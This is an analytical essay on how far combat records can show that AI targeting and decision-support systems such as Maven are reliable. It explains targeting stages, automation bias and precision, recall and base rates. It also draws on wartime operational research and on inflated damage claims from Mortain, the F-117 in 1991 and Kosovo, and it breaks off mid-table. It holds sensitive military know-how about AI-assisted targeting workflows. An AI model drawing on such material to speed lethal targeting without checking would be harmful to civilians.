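# Evaluating AI targeting and decision-support systems under live combat conditions

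## What are AI targeting systems, and what would make one reliable?

AI targeting systems are software that armed forces use to find, rank and propose things to attack. They are a type of AI decision-support system, which gathers and sorts information and makes recommendations while a person formally decides. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the American Maven Smart System as examples already in service.

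Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets with no human step in between. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that the two cause accidental harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may fire at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it.

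Officers, governments and manufacturers often cite a system's record in war as proof that it works. How much the record can prove depends on which task the software performed and what the record measures.

### The stages of targeting

Military staffs divided targeting into stages long before they had AI. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes a six-phase cycle that runs from the commander's objectives to the assessment of the attack. The cycle includes a faster loop, which soldiers call the kill chain, mainly for targets that turn up at short notice. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

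Suppose a drone films a road at dusk, and one of the vehicles is a truck carrying rockets. The video is the sensor data, and it reaches the staff along with satellite images, intercepted calls and reports from the ground.

Next, a person or a program has to notice the truck. This step is called detection, and computer vision (software that finds objects in images) takes over work that analysts used to do by eye. On a Maven screen, a yellow box appears around the object, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

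Identifying a target is separate from detecting it. After a system labels an object in a video "truck", staff still have to determine whether the truck carries rockets or food, and whose it is. They do this by combining sources, and AI can help by linking the video to, for example, an intercepted call about a rocket delivery.

The next step is target nomination, in which a person or a machine proposes attacking the truck. An American staff opens a file on the truck and checks the proposal against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Intelligence agencies can add a further check, known as vetting. The Joint Chiefs' doctrine reserves vetting for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation, because vetting everything would overstretch the agencies. The capacity for careful checking was therefore limited even before software began to increase the number of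 nominations. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reports of Israeli practice that AI has a growing part in target identification, selection and nomination, where it can displace human judgement on legally significant questions.

The staff now has to rank the truck against other targets and match it with a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe how this could work with an advanced system. Analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. One analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for an option that uses aircraft already overhead. The new option uses a bomb with a larger blast, so the software revises the estimate of civilian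 harm.

A commander, advised by a military lawyer, approves or refuses the strike, and a crew carries out any approved strike. No AI formally acts at the moment of approval, but the commander knows the truck largely through labels, scores and options that software produced. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such a system has framed the choice before the person makes it. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that framing more dangerous.

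After a strike, the attacker estimates what it hit and with what effect, a step called battle damage assessment. Maven can store these assessments, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect language models to help process them faster. The same software may therefore help propose a target and later help judge the result of the strike.

Suppose the burnt-out truck turns out to have belonged to a farmer. The software may have mislabelled it. The label may have been right, but an analyst linked the truck to the wrong phone call. The truck may have carried rockets one day and melons the next. Someone may have used an old copy of the no-strike list, the register of things that forces must not attack; Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe this hazard in staffs that keep their lists in separate spreadsheets. Or the bomb may have missed a real rocket truck fifty metres away. An investigator who sees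 only the wreck cannot tell which stage failed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, adds that military systems chain several algorithms together, so the flaws of one feed into the next.

Strike records and post-strike assessments can also miss errors. If an analyst rejects a false detection, no strike follows, so the error never enters the strike record. If nobody rejects it and a farmer's truck is hit, the assessment may read "vehicle destroyed", which is accurate but doesn't show that the target was wrong.

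A 2019 raid in Syria shows how hard it can be to identify where an error occurred. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes how Maven's software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed near the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore an arm off a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Even if Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, so a tally of detections would count the case as a success.

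### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began because American drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. On 26 April 2017, Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work signed the Department of Defense memorandum *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). It gave the new team the narrow first task of developing algorithms to detect and classify objects in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, wanted the algorithms to cover 38 classes of object. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, he said his goal was for one analyst to do two or perhaps three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".

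According to Manson, the algorithms reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, a platform that shows many streams of data on one map. "Maven" now refers to both this platform and the wider programme, which includes the image-recognition algorithms. Praise for "Maven" can therefore refer to the algorithm that spots a truck or to the platform that saves an officer from switching between eight programs, and evidence that one works does little to show that the other does.

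Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the platform's first trial with the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but that by 2022 the platform was central to the corps's targeting. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. It produces a map with labelled detections, a ranked choice of aircraft or other weapons for each target (with time to strike, distance and fuel) and, once a person has approved, the order. Since November 2024 Palantir has also had an arrangement to supply Anthropic's language model Claude on classified networks, and language models let analysts ask the system questions in ordinary English.

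Maven has spread quickly. It had 20,000 users in 2025, and CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 for 2026, though it extrapolates that figure from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. All American combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, had licences by early 2026. In March the Pentagon's leadership ordered that Maven be made a program of record, with a settled place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its units in October, and that about 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer.

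The best-known figure about Maven comes from Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for a research centre at Georgetown University. With Maven, a cell of about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

That is a huge saving of labour, but the comparison includes no count of right and wrong targets for either group. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by targeting efficiency. The settings also differed, since the corps achieved its result in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that build up from simulations to live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war.

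Other figures about Maven also measure speed. An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour because people can check the AI's labels, but it reports no measured error rate. *What is the kill chain*, an official explainer from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, likewise uses the time from detection to strike as the primary measure of effectiveness.

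Staffs could use the time saved for checking, which could make targeting more accurate, or for more strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders with capable software may be tempted to cut people and time further. According to Probasco, Army leaders hope Maven will make it possible to make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. Split evenly among 20 people, that would leave each person 72 seconds per decision.

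### Measuring reliability

Reliability is how often a system's output is correct for a stated task under stated conditions. "Finds tanks" is too vague to score, but "labels tanks correctly in daylight drone video of open desert" can be scored because every frame has a right answer. A good score on that task would be weak evidence of how the system performs in forests or fog. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse when the weather changed and had the developers adjust it.

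The software version is one of the conditions under which a targeting system's reliability is measured. During a contract dispute in 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Any record Maven had built up using Claude would not automatically apply to a system with a different model.

An invented example helps with the remaining terms. Software examines 100 vehicles, of which 10 are real targets, and nominates 12.

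| | Real target | Not a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software nominates it | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Software passes it over | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the system's nominations that are real targets, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of real targets that the system nominates, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The 4 wrong nominations are false positives. The base rate is the share of real targets among everything the system examines, here 10%.

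The software classified 94 of 100 vehicles correctly, but software that never nominated a target would have classified 90 correctly. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the six errors were missed targets and how many were vehicles wrongly nominated as targets.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of vehicles that are real targets. If the same software examines 1,000 vehicles in a district where only 1 in 100 is a real target, and its error rates stay the same, it finds 8 of the 10 real targets and wrongly nominates 44 of the other 990. Its precision falls from 67% to 15%. A precision figure from a battlefield crowded with armour is therefore a poor guide to how the software will perform in a city full of civilian traffic.

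Every such rate also needs a denominator, the total number of cases among which successes or errors are counted. Ukraine's defence ministry states that an AI platform in its Delta system identifies 70% of enemy military equipment in real time. That figure appears to be recall, which would require knowing how much equipment was present, including what the software missed. The ministry gives no matching precision figure. The confidence level beside a nomination can't substitute for one, because Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco caution that image classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence.

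Filling in the table requires knowing which 10 vehicles were real targets. Ground truth is the best available independent finding of what a target was and what happened to it. A counterfactual is what would have happened in the same situation without the system. Confounding occurs when a comparison is misleading because the cases also differ in some other way.

### Three claims in "proven in combat"

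People who call a system "proven in combat" may mean that it functions, that its output is correct, or that it improves on what people did before. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A system functions when it runs on the available networks, takes in the data and gives crews output they can use under pressure. War tests this severely, and Maven has a substantial record in it. Terrill reports that American officials credit Maven with helping them identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

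The same figure does not show that the output was correct. It is like knowing that the table has 12 nominations without knowing how they split into 8 and 4, which only ground truth could reveal. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war.

Whether the system improves on earlier practice depends on how its results compare with what would have happened without it, so its error rate alone cannot answer the question. American-led forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and American aircraft hit a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, both by mistake. Software with mediocre precision might still be better than the staff work behind such strikes, though a patient team of analysts might outperform even software with good precision.

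Shabibi reports that civilian harm rose in Somalia after Maven was introduced there, and finds no evidence that the AI reduced it. The rise counts against a confident claim that Maven made strikes safer, but it doesn't show that Maven made them more dangerous. The US military keeps secret how many of its strikes Maven aided, and any other change in the campaign around the same time could also have affected the level of harm.

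## How did operational researchers learn from combat in the Second World War?

Scientists in the Second World War also had to judge weapons and tactics from combat records in which many things changed at once, and they often succeeded. They called this work operational research, the scientific study of military operations. Morse and Kimball's textbook *Methods of Operations Research* (1951), which grew out of their service with the US Navy's research group, defines the field's purpose as giving commanders a quantitative basis for decisions. Commanders still had to weigh factors outside the analysis, such as politics and morale.

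In Britain the scientists worked in sections inside the headquarters they advised, and the German armed forces had no equivalent. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) dates the first section, which studied radar at Fighter Command, to September 1939. Coastal Command, which hunted submarines, got its section in June 1941, and Bomber Command got one that September.

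### The Butt Report

The RAF turned to bombing Germany at night in 1940 because it was losing too many aircraft by day. Its crews had few navigation aids and often relied on what they could see of the ground. When they came home, they reported which target they had bombed.

Early signs suggested that RAF bombers were missing their targets. The RAF estimated that nearly 300 aircraft had attacked two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen by late December 1940, yet photographs from 24 December showed no major damage to either plant. The air staff didn't grasp the problem at once. Days later, they put forward a plan for an offensive against German oil that assumed half the bombers they sent would find the target.

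In the summer of 1941 D. M. Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, was ordered to examine the evidence of where bomber crews had dropped their bombs. According to Wakelam's *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing* (2011), he reviewed 650 photographs taken between 2 June and 25 July by cameras on the bombers at the moment of bomb release. The ground in each photograph could be compared with the place the crew claimed to have attacked.

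Butt reported in August that, of the aircraft whose crews said they had attacked the target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The share was two in three over the French ports, but one in four over Germany and one in ten over the smog-covered industrial Ruhr. Moonlight mattered as much as geography. Two in five aircraft came within five miles under a full moon, and one in fifteen under a new moon.

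Even these figures overstated the bombers' accuracy. A circle with a five-mile radius covers almost 80 square miles, so a crew that bombed open fields could still be counted as successful. They also left out crews who admitted that they had not reached the target, so fewer than one in three of all the bombers sent came within five miles of it.

The crews may have been honest but mistaken, because in the dark they could not tell that they were over the wrong town. More reports from them would only have repeated the mistake. The camera recorded the bomber's position whatever the crew believed, but not what the bombs destroyed, so Butt had measured only navigation.

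### Guns on merchant ships

Early in the war, aircraft were damaging many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The British put anti-aircraft guns on some of the ships, but the guns were expensive and needed elsewhere, and their crews had little training. Morse and Kimball report that the argument over whether to keep arming the ships lasted nearly a year. The first figure from the records looked bad for the guns, which had shot down the attacking plane in only about 4% of attacks.

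The analysts then reconsidered the purpose of the guns, which was to protect merchant ships. A gun could do that by spoiling a pilot's aim, even if it never hit the plane. So they compared ships that had fired their guns with ships that had no guns or had not used them. In low-level attacks, the bombing was considerably less accurate when the guns were firing, and the ship was less than half as likely to sink. The records of dive-bombing attacks also suggested that firing the guns protected ships, and this evidence settled the argument in favour of the guns.

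Both measures were accurate, but they supported opposite conclusions about the same weapon. The choice of measure also mattered for convoys. The Allies needed to know what share of ships was lost on the crossing, and on that measure large convoys were clearly safer. Sinkings per attack didn't show this advantage, because submarines sank about as many ships per attack in large convoys as in small ones, and the same number of sinkings is a smaller share of a large convoy.

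The comparison of ships was not an experiment, and it may overstate how much the guns helped. Some ships had guns but did not fire them, perhaps because the attacker had surprised the crew. A ship caught by surprise would probably have been easier to hit anyway.

Protection also has to be worth its cost, as anti-torpedo nets show. The nets, which hung from booms along a ship's sides, could stop about 85% of one German torpedo type and 20% of another, or 59% of the mix that submarines carried. Since they covered three-quarters of the ship, the overall protection was 44%. Of about 600 ships that carried nets, only 25 had encountered a torpedo when the analysts took stock, and ten of those had their nets in use. The analysts estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of three or four ships, at an initial cost of about twice the value of those ships and their cargoes, and recommended fitting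 no more.

### Wald and the aircraft that did not return

Butt and the naval analysts could look at a sample of the cases that interested them, but Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, could not. He wanted to know how likely a hit was to bring down an aircraft, and the only aircraft anyone could inspect were those that had survived their hits. Treating survivors as if they represented the whole group is called survivorship bias.

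Wald's wartime memoranda, published only after his death as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), include an example in which 400 aircraft are sent out. Of these, 320 return without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. The other 20 do not return. None of the 102 hits on the returning aircraft was fatal, so anyone who looked only at those aircraft would conclude that hits are harmless.

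Wald got around this by imagining that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, which mark an aircraft without harming it. All 400 aircraft would then have come home, and their marks could have been counted. The share of aircraft with *i* marks is b_i. With real bullets, an aircraft has some chance *q* of surviving each hit, so its chance of surviving two hits is *q*², and its chance of surviving *i* hits is *q*^*i*. The share that actually returns with *i* hits, a_i, is therefore b_i × *q*^*i*. Dividing by *q*^*i* gives b_i = a_i/*q*^*i*, so the unobserved share b_i can be calculated from *q* and the observed share a_i.

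One more fact is needed to find *q*. If every missing aircraft was hit, then the aircraft with one or more marks are simply all those that did not return unhit. Their share is 1 − a_0, or 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. So the sum of a_i/*q*^*i* must equal 0.20:

0.08/*q* + 0.05/*q*² + 0.01/*q*³ + 0.005/*q*⁴ + 0.005/*q*⁵ = 0.20

The only value of *q* between 0 and 1 that fits is about 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15% chance of bringing the aircraft down. Putting 0.85 back into the formula gives the number of the 20 missing aircraft that belong in each row.

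| Hits | Returned | Would have returned if the bullets were dummies | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 380 | 400 | 20 |

In another of Wald's examples, a fifth of the aircraft fail to return instead of a twentieth, but *q* is almost the same, at 0.87. These aircraft are hit far more often but are no more fragile. A commander who compared only the loss rates could easily have blamed the aircraft for losses caused by a more dangerous mission.

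The answer depends on Wald's assumption that the figures for the 400 aircraft had no sampling error, although the number that returned with five hits, two, could easily have been one or four by chance. He also assumed that earlier hits don't weaken an aircraft, that no aircraft took more hits than the worst-damaged survivor, and that enemy fire caused every loss. If five of the 20 missing aircraft had crashed from engine failure without being hit, *q* would rise to about 0.88, and the chance that a hit would bring down an aircraft would fall from 15% to 12%. Analysts could not have detected this by examining the returning aircraft. In later memoranda, Wald relaxed the assumption about earlier hits and calculated limits on the chances instead of a single value.

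He also knew how many aircraft had taken off. Without that total, he could not have known that 20 were missing and would have had no value for the right-hand side of the equation.

Wald saw that returning aircraft had few hits on their most vulnerable parts because aircraft hit there had not come back. His colleague W. Allen Wallis confirmed this reasoning in a later note, writing that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most holes. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* finds very little evidence for the popular story that Wald told the generals to put armour where the returning aircraft had no holes, and the memoranda contain no such advice. According to CNA, the research centre that published the memoranda, analysts later applied his method to data from Korea and Vietnam.

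### Dyson and the bomber crews

The physicist Freeman Dyson was 19 when he joined Bomber Command's research section in July 1943. At the time, only about a quarter of crews survived a full tour of 30 operations. In *A Failure of Intelligence*, Dyson (2006) recalls that the Command told crews their chances would improve after the first few operations, and that the crews believed it.

A simple comparison of veterans with novices could mislead if the two groups flew different aircraft or went on different raids. Dyson had already met this problem, an example of confounding, when he studied MONICA, a radar in the bomber's tail that squealed when another aircraft came up behind. Halifax bombers, which had high loss rates, were more likely than Lancasters to carry it, but the Command also tended to send Halifaxes on the less dangerous raids.

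Dyson's solution was to compare only aircraft of the same type on the same raid, for instance Lancasters over Berlin on a single night. Suppose a raid includes 100 Halifaxes, 40 of them with MONICA, and five are lost. If MONICA makes no difference, about two of the five should have carried it. Dyson worked out this expected number for each raid and aircraft type, subtracted it from the actual number, and added up the differences. The total was slightly above zero and well within the range of chance, so MONICA had not measurably reduced losses.

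Dyson compared aircraft that carried MONICA, a warning radar, with aircraft that did not. Crews disliked the false alarms and usually switched the device off, so the comparison showed how MONICA performed as crews used it but was a poor test of what it could have done if they had left it on. It therefore doesn't quite support Dyson's conclusion that the crews had been right to switch it off.

When Dyson applied the same method to experience, he found that veterans were dying at the same rate as novices. 429sqn.ca's *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command* quotes an earlier account in which he says that a previous study by the section had found that experience did protect crews. That finding was correct in 1942, but the effect had disappeared by 1944.

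The likely reason was a German weapon called *Schräge Musik*, a set of guns that fired upwards from a night fighter at 60 degrees. The fighter approached from below, where the bomber's crew could not see it, so a veteran's skill at spotting and dodging attackers was useless. Dyson calls the failure to detect these guns the section's greatest failure. The section had clues besides the loss figures. About 1% of the airmen who went down over occupied countries made their way back to England, and most of those whom the section interviewed had never seen a fighter and remembered only a sudden burst of cannon fire.

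Dyson's accounts differ on how much the analysts knew. In the earlier one, they already had a theory of upward-firing guns. In the 2006 essay, they did not know the guns existed and learned of them too late to respond. In an interview for Web of Stories, he says they found out only after the war. These are all recollections, so they are weak evidence on the timing, but they agree that upward-firing guns explain why experience stopped helping.

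Surviving crews also misjudged what was killing other crews. They often saw other bombers nearly hit them and almost never saw a fighter, so they feared collisions more and were tempted to leave the protection of the bomber stream. Dyson estimated the real risk from collisions that crews had survived, much as Wald might have done. He knew of seven over Germany in which both bombers survived. In training flights over England, three collisions were fatal for every one that was not, which suggested 21 fatal collisions over Germany, or 42 lost aircraft. In 60,000 flights that was a loss rate of 0.07%, against about 5% from all causes. The ratio of fatal to non-fatal collisions might have been different over Germany, but only a very large difference would have made collisions the main danger.

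### The conditions for learning from combat

All this work needed many similar events. Morse and Kimball treat repetition as what makes an operation open to scientific study. In antisubmarine flying, individual experience was no substitute. "There was no such thing as an experienced antisubmarine air crew," Morse said, as quoted by HistoryNet. Crews met submarines too rarely to learn from their own attacks, so analysts had to pool everyone's reports.

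Land battles were harder to study. No. 2 Operational Research Section's *Operational Research in Northwest Europe* (1946), a record of work with the British army after D-Day, describes even the smallest battle as a bewildering mixture of variables. The section's study of Operation Goodwood, a large attack near Caen in July 1944, went badly because the team was too small and the enemy still held some of the bombed places. After that, the section's members studied the orders before a battle and watched the battle itself, and they relied heavily on inspecting the ground, as they did at Mortain.

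Operational researchers needed records that did not depend on what the participants believed. Bomb-release cameras met that requirement, but much of the other evidence did not. In a passage quoted by Wakelam, Basil Dickins, who headed Bomber Command's operational research section, complained that essential data were scanty and often unreliable, and that the sample from a raid might be biased. Analysts also had to judge claims impartially, because the crew of any ship or aircraft that dropped a depth charge near a submarine was apt to claim a kill.

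Analysts needed access to commanders and enough independence to contradict them. Dyson contrasts Dickins with Patrick Blackett, the physicist who built up operational research for the navy. Blackett was a former naval officer with a secure university career, and he could threaten to resign if the admirals ignored him. Dickins was a civil servant, and Dyson thought his prospects depended on telling the commander, Sir Arthur Harris, what he wanted to hear. Dyson and his immediate chief wanted to remove two gun turrets from each bomber, which they thought would make it 50 miles an hour faster and cut the crew from seven to five, but Dickins never pressed the idea on Harris.

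Wakelam describes friendlier relations between the scientists and their commanders. Dickins recorded that his commanders encouraged the section and welcomed frank advice. When the scientists reviewed 12 failed or disappointing attacks on Essen in 1942 and recommended flares and marker bombs, the senior staff praised the report and Harris ordered his bomber groups to study it. The two accounts can both be right, because a headquarters can readily accept advice that serves its plans and still ignore evidence that contradicts its claims. The Essen report was about how to hit a city that Harris already wanted to hit, while the evidence on turrets and experience went against what the Command told its own men.

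Finally, somebody had to be free to change a tactic and compare the results. British aircraft attacking submarines had set their depth charges to explode at 50 feet. In half of the recorded attacks, the submarine was still at least partly visible when the charge fell. These attacks had the best chance of success, but 50 feet was too deep for them. Coastal Command switched to 25 feet, and within a few months its attacks were more than twice as effective. But the new rules also barred attacks on submarines that had been under water for more than half a minute. Dropping the least promising attacks would raise the success rate by itself, so the shallower setting can't account for all of the improvement.

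Comparing two weapons in use at the same time avoids some of that trouble. The US Navy introduced an electric torpedo that left no visible wake, hoping this would make up for its lower speed. Analysts compared it with the older steam torpedoes over the same four months and within a single command, and they excluded long-range shots, which would have favoured the electric model. Against merchant ships, the steam torpedoes succeeded 1.14 times as often. Enemy escorts were no more likely to counterattack after a steam torpedo, so the missing wake gave submarines almost no extra protection from counterattack. The analysts estimated that if American submarines had carried only electric torpedoes in 1944, Japan would have lost about 100 fewer merchant ships than if they had carried only steam ones. Morse and Kimball add that nobody could have known this before trying the weapon in combat.

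The best of these studies depended on facts about the analysts' own side. The British knew which of their ships had sunk and how many bombers had left and how many had returned, and Butt's photographs recorded where British aircraft were. By contrast, an armed force needs ground truth from enemy-held territory to score an AI system's target nominations.

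## Why do armed forces misjudge what they have hit?

Armed forces seldom control the ground they have just bombed, so they must estimate the results from a distance. American doctrine divides this work, called battle damage assessment, into three questions: what physical damage the weapon did, whether the target can still function, and how its loss affects the larger system it belonged to, such as an air defence network. The answers can differ, as when a bomb wrecks the roof of a command bunker but the staff underneath keep working.

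Analysts start with the crew's report and any video from the aircraft. Later they may add satellite and drone images, intercepted messages and informants' reports. All this evidence has gaps. An overhead image shows a building's roof but not its cellar. From 15,000 feet, a crew may mistake a lorry for a tank, or a decoy for either. Two crews may claim the same tank, and a third may bomb the wreck the next day and claim it again. Crews and commanders also want to report success, but the Butt Report showed in 1941 that even honest crews can be badly wrong.

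Usually nobody can tell how large these errors are, but in a few campaigns troops or inspectors reached the sites soon enough to compare the claims with the wrecks.

### Mortain, 1944

On 7 August 1944, German armoured divisions attacked through the Norman town of Mortain, hoping to reach the sea and cut off the American forces that had broken out to the south. When the mist cleared around midday, rocket-armed RAF Typhoon fighter-bombers began attacking the columns and continued for about eight hours. Their pilots flew 294 sorties in the area and claimed 84 tanks destroyed, 35 probably destroyed and 21 damaged.

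No. 2 Operational Research Section searched the ground after the Germans withdrew. Price reports in *The rocket-firing Typhoons in Normandy* that the survey found 43 German tanks. Rockets had destroyed seven and bombs two. Ground weapons had destroyed 19, crews had abandoned or blown up 11, and the investigators could not explain the other four. The pilots had claimed about nine tanks for every one that the survey credited to aircraft.

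Evidence the RAF already had about the rockets' accuracy also casts doubt on the claims. A study of attacks that spring had estimated the chance of hitting a tank with a salvo of eight rockets at about 0.7%. The Typhoons fired 2,088 rockets that day, or 261 salvoes, which at that rate would have hit about two tanks. The tanks near Mortain stood nose to tail, so a rocket that missed one might have hit the next, but that hardly explains how the pilots could have hit the 84 they claimed.

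The pilots were poorly placed to count the tanks they hit. *Typhoons in the Battle of Mortain, August 1944* (2019), a blog post that reprints the RAF's official narrative, explains that a pilot had to pull out of his dive as soon as he had fired, so no camera recorded where the rockets landed. Smoke and dust covered the battlefield. Several pilots probably claimed the same tank, and they tended to call any armoured vehicle a tank. German reports also blamed aircraft for most of the tank losses, but Price attributes this partly to the smoke and partly to the army's wish to blame the Luftwaffe. The German reports are therefore weaker confirmation of the pilots' claims than they appear.

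The blog post also challenges the survey because the investigators arrived on 12 August, five days after the Typhoons' only day in the battle, and most of the wrecks they recorded lay in a small area north of Mortain. Before they arrived, gunners may have hit tanks that aircraft had already disabled, and German salvage crews may have towed others away. These are fair objections to the total of 43, but salvage explains less well why the survey credited so few tanks to aircraft. A direct hit from a rocket or bomb usually left a tank beyond repair, as Price points out, so salvage crews had little reason to take it. The RAF's own investigators surveyed the same places and reached very similar conclusions.

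Defenders of the Typhoons argue more convincingly that wrecks were the wrong thing to count. Prisoners said tank crews were extremely frightened of the rockets even though they knew a direct hit was unlikely. Pilots saw crews leave their tanks and run for cover. That evening the chief of staff of the German Seventh Army reported that the attack had been at a standstill since one o'clock because of the fighter-bombers. American infantry had also fought hard to stop it, but fear of air attack clearly mattered.

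The same was true later that month, when the Germans retreated from Falaise. Investigators examined 385 of the armoured vehicles left behind and attributed only 18 to rockets and bombs. Crews had destroyed or abandoned 269, mostly for lack of fuel. Aircraft had helped cause that shortage by shooting up supply lorries.

A low count of wrecks therefore understated what the aircraft achieved, much as the count of planes shot down had understated the value of guns on merchant ships. The pilots' claims were still too high. Even if air attack led to all 11 of the losses at Mortain that crews caused themselves, aircraft would account for only 20 of the 43 tanks. The claimed figure of 84 would badly mislead anyone who used it to judge how well pilots, or software, could identify and hit a tank.

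### The F-117 over Iraq, 1991

Video should have removed much of this guesswork. In the 1991 war against Iraq, F-117 stealth aircraft filmed their laser-guided bombs falling. The Pentagon later told Congress that 1,634 of the 2,040 bombs dropped by F-117s, or 80%, had hit their targets.

In *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, checked this claim against the F-117 wing's own database. It found that 535 of the 1,677 recorded hits, almost a third, lacked supporting video or conflicted with other entries. In 96 cases there was no video, and in 69 the tape was poor or did not show the impact. Beside 49 hits, the wing's analysts had typed remarks such as "Dud wpn" or "Hit on wrong bunker". For 360 hits, they had recorded how far the bomb fell from its aim point. The largest distance was about 540 feet, but half were under about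 16 feet, so many of these bombs may still have had the intended effect. Some hits had more than one of these problems.

The wing had also changed its definition of a hit. In peacetime training, a bomb that landed more than three feet from the aim point was a gross error, and a drop without video counted as a miss. During the war, officers counted a hit if they thought the bomb had probably harmed the enemy, even if it struck the bunker next to the intended one. Commanders might reasonably want to know whether a bomb harmed the enemy, but counting hits this way doesn't measure accuracy.

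Where video was missing, the F-117 wing accepted its pilots' reports on the grounds that the aircraft had shown superior accuracy. The figures that later supported the F-117's reputation therefore depended partly on that reputation. Air Force analysts were stricter with other crews, crediting A-10 pilots with one of every three tanks they claimed and F-111F pilots with half of the tanks they claimed without video.

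GAO could not determine the true hit rate, partly because the wing had reused some of the tapes. It estimated a rate between 55%, if every doubtful hit was a miss, and 80%, if every one was real. The Pentagon's 80% covered only bombs that pilots dropped. On a quarter of the 2,271 planned strikes they dropped none, mostly because of bad weather. Multiplying the hit rate by the 75% chance of dropping a bomb gives a 41% to 60% chance that a planned strike hit its target.

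The Pentagon accepted that GAO had corrected an exaggerated figure, but argued that hitting the target with even two bombs in five was a huge advance. Frederick Frostic, a Pentagon official quoted in The Spokesman-Review, also objected that advanced weapons could not fairly be compared with older ones because they had faced the toughest defences. His objection is a serious challenge to GAO's comparisons between aircraft, but it does not address the missing video.

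Poor assessment also sent pilots back to targets they had already destroyed. At Tallil airfield, at least seven laser-guided bombs hit one bunker, although aircraft video showed that the third and fourth had done the required damage. The later bombs would have raised a hit rate without achieving anything more.

Even a perfect count of hits would have left out the targets that planners never listed. American analysts judged during the war that bombing had destroyed 16 of the 21 Iraqi sites that planners had classed as nuclear, biological or chemical. United Nations inspectors later visited more than 60 locations in connection with chemical weapons alone. They found evidence that such weapons had been present during the bombing at only a few places, and one of these, Khamisiyah, was not among the 21. The score of 16 out of 21 measures the bombing's success against listed sites and does not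 show what share of all such sites the list included.

### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop its forces' violence against Kosovo's Albanians. On 10 June, as the campaign ended, Defense Secretary William Cohen said that it had destroyed more than a third of the armoured vehicles in Kosovo and more than half of the artillery. That summer, an inspection team visited 429 locations and found 26 wrecked tanks and self-propelled guns.

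In September NATO published lower figures than Cohen's. The Associated Press (1999) reported that some of the supposed targets were decoys, or the same target hit several times. The Independent gave NATO's breakdown of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. NATO had validated 93 of them, 26 from the wrecks and 67 from other sources. It rejected 19 as duplicates and nine as decoys, and could not confirm the other 60.

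The following May, *Newsweek* magazine published much lower numbers from a draft of the inspection team's report.

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
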